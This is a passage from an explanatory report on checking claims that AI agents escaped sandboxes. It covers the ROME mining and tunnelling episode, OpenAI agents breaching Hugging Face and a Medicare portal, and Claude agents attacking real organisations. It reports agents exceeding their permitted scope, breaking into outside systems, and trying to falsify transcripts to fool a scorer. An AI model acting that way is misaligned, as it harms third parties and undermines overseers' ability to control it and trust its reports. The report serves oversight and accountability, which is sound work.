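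A post on X in March 2026, attributed to Alibaba, gave a much milder account. It said that a model was assigned to find out why a server's processor was unusually busy, and that the model decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. According to the post, everything happened inside a strictly isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside. The assigned task would explain why mining came up, since hidden miners are a well-known cause of a busy processor. But the account is hard to reconcile with recurring alerts and a tunnel to an outside address. The post may describe one run out of several, or it may be an unacknowledged correction of the paper.

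The paper had attracted little notice until March, when the head of another AI company quoted the passage on X, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). The retellings then drifted in different directions:

- Axios had the agent mining in its headline and opening sentence, and only further down described it as "attempting" to mine.
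- The Block added a motive, that the agent had apparently decided more computing power and money would help with its tasks. The paper calls the acts "instrumental side effects", which is vague enough to invite that reading, but it also states that the tasks didn't require them.
- Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* wrote that the behaviour had not appeared in training. In the paper, it appeared on the training servers, and the firewall was simply where the team first saw it.
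- An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), presents the mining as fact. Its reasons for listing the event include a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. Axios had mentioned that unrelated lawsuit in passing, so the entry was probably based on the Axios article.

By October, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) had listed the tunnel and the mining, without qualification, as an example of what its proposed checks might catch. All five accounts depend on the same few paragraphs, so their agreement adds no evidence. Axios and The Block asked Alibaba for comment and got no immediate reply.

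An agent probably ran commands for tunnelling and mining that nobody had requested. The team's records were consistent, and it would be odd for a company to invent this story about its own servers. The paper doesn't identify any barrier that the agent defeated, so readers can't tell whether this was an escape or a scope violation.

Outsiders could still test whether the story is plausible. Wang and colleagues rebuild a reported incident offline, together with a control that lacks only the supposed cause, and run current models on both. Five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33% of runs when the cause was present and in at most 1% when it wasn't. For ROME, researchers could give an agent the audit from the X post on both a busy server and a quiet one, and count how often it starts a miner on each.

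Researchers could also test ROME itself, since The Block describes it as open source. But the team prepared examples of safe behaviour for its later training, so good behaviour by the released model would be weak evidence of how the earlier version behaved. If the released model did start a miner, that would show only that this can happen, not that it happened at Alibaba.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to minimise

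| Who | Why make it bigger | Why make it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | the model looks powerful | lawsuits, regulators and worried customers |
| Security vendor | fear sells protection | its own product may have had the flaw |
| Victim | a formidable intruder is a better excuse than a weak password | customers may leave |
| Official | a threat supports a request for money or powers | the public wants reassurance, and someone may ask who missed the warnings |
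| Press | an escape attracts more readers than a wrong setting | reporters need the laboratories to keep talking to them |
| Researcher | an alarming case supports the paper's proposal | access to data may depend on the laboratory |

Several of these interests applied in the November outages. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was asking Congress for another $50 billion for air traffic control, and the head of the FAA said the old network badly needed replacing. L3Harris used the word "incompatibility," which spreads the blame between its own installation and another company's product. Mullin's theory blamed nobody who could dispute it. That is convenient for an official trying to calm the public, though there is no evidence that this was why he repeated it.

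A statement that hurts whoever makes it, such as JFrog's admission of a flaw, deserves extra weight. This rule works less well for an AI laboratory, because admitting that a model broke out is both embarrassing and impressive, and an outsider can't easily tell which effect the company expected to be larger. Similarly, the ROME story embarrassed Alibaba but also gave the team a reason for the safety data that the same section of the paper introduces.

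A claim should be checked more carefully when its source has an incentive to make it, but it may still be true. L3Harris, for example, had a motive to blame an incompatibility, and there may well have been one.

### Tracing a report back

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorts evidence into three levels. Level A is attributable evidence from someone involved, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is reputable reporting that names its source for the claim. Level C is inference, unverified synthesis, or wording found only in an AI-generated answer. Level C evidence may suggest questions but can't establish facts. The paper also warns of "source laundering", in which an AI-generated answer places a publisher's name next to a paragraph and the reader assumes the publisher supports all of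 it.

The levels measure how close a source is to the event, not whether it is right. Hamilton's talk would have qualified for Level A. A reader therefore also needs to ask what the source had seen:

1. Find the first document. Follow each story to the one it cites until you reach somebody who claims to have seen the event or its records. Stories that share an unusual phrase usually share a source.
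2. Date it. Write down when the event happened, when the first document appeared and when the news stories came out. The ROME paper was more than two months old when it became news.
3. List who saw the logs. For the Hugging Face attack, the list includes OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research. For ROME it has one entry, and for Mullin's theory it has none.
4. Compare the verbs. "Could" describes an ability, perhaps from a test in which someone ordered the act. "Tried" is compatible with a barrier that held. "Did" needs evidence of an effect. Look also for words such as "simulated" that are in the first document and missing from the story.
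5. Look for corrections where the claim first appeared. A newspaper that copied the claim may never update its own version.

The steps won't always establish whether a story is true, but they can show when it is too early to believe it. Before Hamilton's correction, a reader who followed them would have found a first document, a date and a direct statement that the event had happened, but nobody who had seen a log.

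### Revisions and retractions

A retraction, such as Hamilton's, withdraws the claim that the event took place, while a revision changes only part of the account. Anthropic revised its announcement about GTG-1002 by correcting the request rate, which was one indication of how automated the campaign was, but it still maintained that the campaign had happened.

Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a more substantial revision. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic changed its explanation of why Claude had attacked real organisations, but not its account of who had acted. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its labels for the models' conduct now include "recklessness" and "biased reasoning" (reading the evidence selectively to justify continuing). Investigators often know who acted long before they know why, so a company that never revised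 its explanation after such an incident would be more suspicious than one that did.

People with an interest in the story can blur the difference between changing a detail and withdrawing the main claim. A critic may say that a laboratory has "changed its story" when only a date has changed, and a company may call it a clarification when it withdraws the main claim. Writing down the five claims before and after the change shows what was changed. If the later version still includes the boundary, the crossing and the actor, it still describes an escape.

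An honest revision includes its date, what the old version said and the evidence for the change. The X post about ROME did not specify which parts of the paper it was meant to replace, so anyone who cites the case has to choose between the account of a tunnel to an outside address and the account of a sealed sandbox, or mention both.

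## Who can check a report, and with what access

Outsiders can't settle which account of ROME is right, because Alibaba holds the firewall entries and the transcripts. In most of the other incidents of 2026, more than one organisation had records or could demand them, but no organisation could test all five claims on its own.

| Verifier | What it can see | What it usually can't see | Who pays for it or controls it |
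|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | prompts, transcripts, sandbox settings, the model | what happened on the victim's machines | itself |
| Affected organisation | its own logs, changed files and stolen credentials | the sandbox, the prompt, which model it was | itself, with customers to reassure |
| Hired forensic firm | the logs and disk copies that its client hands over | anything outside its contract | the client, often through lawyers |
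| Independent evaluator | transcripts and staff, under an agreement | whatever the agreement leaves out | its own funders pay, but the developer controls access |
| Regulator or court | records that it can compel | records that nobody kept, or that lie outside its jurisdiction | the public pays, and the law sets its powers |
| Outside readers | what the others publish | everything else | nobody |

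The developer has the most access and may be the only party that can afford a large search. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

But the developer also decides where to look. Anthropic's first review, of 141,006 runs, missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August, before METR had investigated anything, because it had to prepare a full set of material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

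Courts and prosecutors can demand records that a developer would prefer to withhold. Prosecutors in the United States can decline a case, although Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, argues in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint. The evidence in a criminal investigation may also stay secret for years.

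Reporters have no such powers, but they can publicize incidents that a company has kept quiet. OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters made it public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research saw more of the July attack than any other outsider, on terms that OpenAI agreed to and could partly set. They reached the agreement on 29 July, and three researchers started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. The visit was planned for two days, but after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

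OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, but checking whether that was the first time was out of scope. The period excludes the agents' first internet access in May and their takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July.

The parties agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about the benchmark's contribution. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check it. Because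 the two reports came out on the same day, readers could easily think that one confirms the other.

METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits paid for the analysis and were of little other use to METR, so they create a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would have. But the investigation still depended on OpenAI's goodwill, both for the credits and for a higher limit on how much text the researchers could process, which OpenAI raised from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

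OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

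For the five claims, this access was worth very different amounts:

- **Actor.** The support is strong. METR could trace messages and attacks to particular runs, though a few of those transcripts contained altered tool calls.
- **Direction.** The support is good. The researchers had the agents' instructions and reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't question the main model or examine how OpenAI had trained it.
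- **Crossing.** The transcripts show what agents sent and what came back. Hugging Face's logs are better evidence that the commands took effect.
- **Boundary.** The support is weak. METR had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, so it could read what agents wrote about being blocked but could not inspect the controls that blocked them.
- **Description.** METR could count agents and messages, but not establish how much damage they did.

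METR also relied on OpenAI to provide a complete record. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign to the contrary. An investigator who can log in and collect the files doesn't need that assurance.

### CrowdStrike worked for the lawyers

OpenAI lists the security firm CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel" and says it engaged CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to validate key findings and suggest improvements. A forensic firm can be better placed than METR to check the sandbox boundary because it routinely examines configuration files and server logs.

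The client controls the result, which is a problem for readers. In the United States, work that a firm does for a company's lawyers may be legally privileged, so the company can often refuse to hand it over in a lawsuit. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give opposing lawyers a forensic report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

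OpenAI had good reason to hire a firm like CrowdStrike through its lawyers, since victims might sue. CrowdStrike also has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI would take a large risk by misstating what CrowdStrike found. But "validated key findings" is OpenAI's description of CrowdStrike's work. To use it as corroboration, a reader would need to know which findings CrowdStrike tested, which records it checked them against, and whether it disagreed with any.

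### Anthropic's later terms

METR got much wider access at Anthropic that autumn. Its agreement to investigate the four Claude incidents was for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. The agreement covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff could share confidential information with METR.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

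Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion for privileged information matters after an escape, because a developer that runs its whole forensic investigation through lawyers could keep the best evidence about the boundary from even this evaluator. Anthropic hasn't said it would do this, and an agreement could prevent it by guaranteeing access to the original logs.

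Readers can't tell which terms applied from the evaluator's name alone. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. It was still a much more limited check than the new arrangement allows.

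Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those on the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR is on the highest tier. An evaluator on the lowest tier could write an honest report that is never published, so the public can infer less from the absence of a report when the evaluator needs permission to publish.

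### Making outside investigations routine

The Decoder reports that, besides proposing that models be rerun, METR asked companies in July to log every incident in which agents act against their users' intentions and to examine the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these examinations or at least review them thoroughly. Narrower initial inquiries could establish the basic facts while the full examinations continued.

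METR's report of May 2026 uses 44 incidents as its main evidence that one-off inquiries aren't enough. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information for the report. The misbehaviour wasn't confined to one company or one faulty benchmark. The total can't be used as a rate of escape, because it includes invented results as well as break-outs, and nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded.

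METR also wants investigators to look for causes in training, because repairing a sandbox may not change what a model tries to do. Cotra similarly told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" while the agents inside them keep getting better. This is a reason to investigate what directed the model as carefully as the sandbox boundary, though the boundary is no less important for establishing that an escape took place.

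Companies have three serious objections, the first of which concerns trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An investigator may need the very information that companies most want to protect, such as the training details that OpenAI kept out of METR's report. Companies could let the evaluator see this information and tell the public whether any redaction affected its conclusions, but readers still couldn't test those conclusions themselves.

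Security is a stronger objection. Transcripts of a successful attack may contain working methods and live credentials, and every outsider with access is another target. Attackers had already tried to get into METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If evaluators work on the developer's premises and machines, the developer doesn't need to send copies elsewhere. A dishonest evaluator could still leak secrets, but developers already have ways of limiting the same risk from employees.

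The objection about disclosure is the hardest to answer. A company that invites investigators may get worse publicity than one that says nothing, and its competitors will notice. METR felt this pressure in its own drafting. A legal duty to report would help because every developer would face the same scrutiny. Cotra called for rules "enforced uniformly and fairly", and OpenAI has said it would welcome mandatory reporting. But rules need to cover the search as well as the report. A duty to report what a company finds doesn't make it search, and if penalties for late reports were heavy and nobody checked the searches, a company might decide not to reread its old transcripts.

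Developers now choose the evaluator, and a company could favour one that asks easy questions. A regulator could appoint the evaluator instead, though that would be somewhat slower.

### What the law required by December 2026

The new AI laws were written with deaths and disasters in mind, so many escapes fall outside them.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
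| EU AI Act, Article 55 | a serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment | "without undue delay" | the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | not required |
| EU code of practice | the same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | the AI Office | not required |
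| California's SB 53 | a "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | individual reports are exempt from public-records law; the office issues anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | a safety incident, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | annual reports by the office |

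Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Its trigger, deadline and recipient may differ from California's, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day limit for cyberattacks seems to fit the July incident, but OpenAI could argue that it had to report only GPT-5.6 Sol's part. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market.

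California law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts might qualify, since ExploitGym was meant to test hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

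Claude's intrusions into real companies are harder to fit into California's reporting criteria, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic says the models never tried to conceal what they did. An incident can therefore meet every test for a serious scope violation, or even an escape, without requiring a report in California.

None of the duties in the table requires the developer to tell the victim. Data-protection or contract law may require it in some cases. A report to California authorities doesn't help a company abroad save its logs.

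### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (the morning of 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Because the agent was doing its research on the web, the barrier it broke through was the government's rather than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective search of its agents' runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion and at least four weeks after finding it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives an hour-by-hour account of what followed, based on documents laid before parliament in November. OpenAI had emailed an address for tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed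 the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

By then, the flaw had stayed open for 88 days after the breach. Someone else could have used it during that time, so a suspicious file or log entry found in September was weaker evidence against the agent than it would have been in June. The delay made it harder for the government to check the claim that the agent was responsible.

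Logs also expire. On a system that keeps them for 90 days, the entries for 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email. Services Australia was still reviewing its logs on 18 September. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the agency would have had five weeks to copy the entries, even with a 90-day limit.

By then the agency was also working from OpenAI's account. Its staff reviewed the logs to make sure the model's activities "were limited to what was in their notification". This check was sensible but less independent than the reconstruction Hugging Face had begun before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, acknowledged that the government's systems had not detected the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,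 agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

The official account of the breach's extent also changed. When the government announced the breach on 24 September, its deputy prime minister described the agent's contacts with three other websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of those websites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five government websites.

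Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. This is reasonable, because a false alarm can waste a victim's time and damage reputations. But a victim can start preserving evidence after being told only the date and the system involved, and asked to keep the logs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to notify immediately and send regular updates. Kwon told the hearing that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

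### What a published report should contain

A useful report lets a stranger find a mistake in it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's August report left out the prompt it had given the agents and contained almost no raw evidence, whereas Hugging Face's included code and material from its systems. At a minimum, a developer should publish:

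1. **The instructions.** This means the exact system prompt, task and tool permissions, and any later warnings. Anthropic's account of its four incidents shows why the details matter: none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.
2. **The barrier.** The report should identify the control that was in force, give the date of the settings and say how investigators confirmed that it blocked the direct route. It can name a flaw by its class and public reference number without explaining how to exploit it.
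3. **Evidence from the far side.** For each important crossing, readers need the time in UTC, the kind of record and who held it. The report should say whether the victim found the evidence before or after hearing the developer's account.
4. **The models and the number of runs.** Seven runs produced Anthropic's four incidents. Readers also need the total number of runs, including those in which nothing happened, and a list of the safeguards that were switched off.
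5. **At least one complete transcript,** with every redaction marked. Anthropic published the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. Outsiders can use it to judge Anthropic's change of mind about whether the model really believed it was in a simulation.
6. **Indicators for other possible victims,** such as addresses, account names and file hashes. Affected organisations should get these first if immediate publication would help attackers.
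7. **Five dates:** when the event began and ended, when the first alert came, when someone understood it, and when the victim was told.
8. **The limits of the search.** The report should state which records investigators searched, which were missing, and how many known cases the search method caught.
9. **The terms of any outside review:** who chose and paid the reviewers, what they could not see, and whether the developer could veto or redact their findings.

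Some transcripts will be too dangerous or too private to publish. The developer can instead publish their hashes with the report, for use by any evaluator or court that later gets access to the transcripts.
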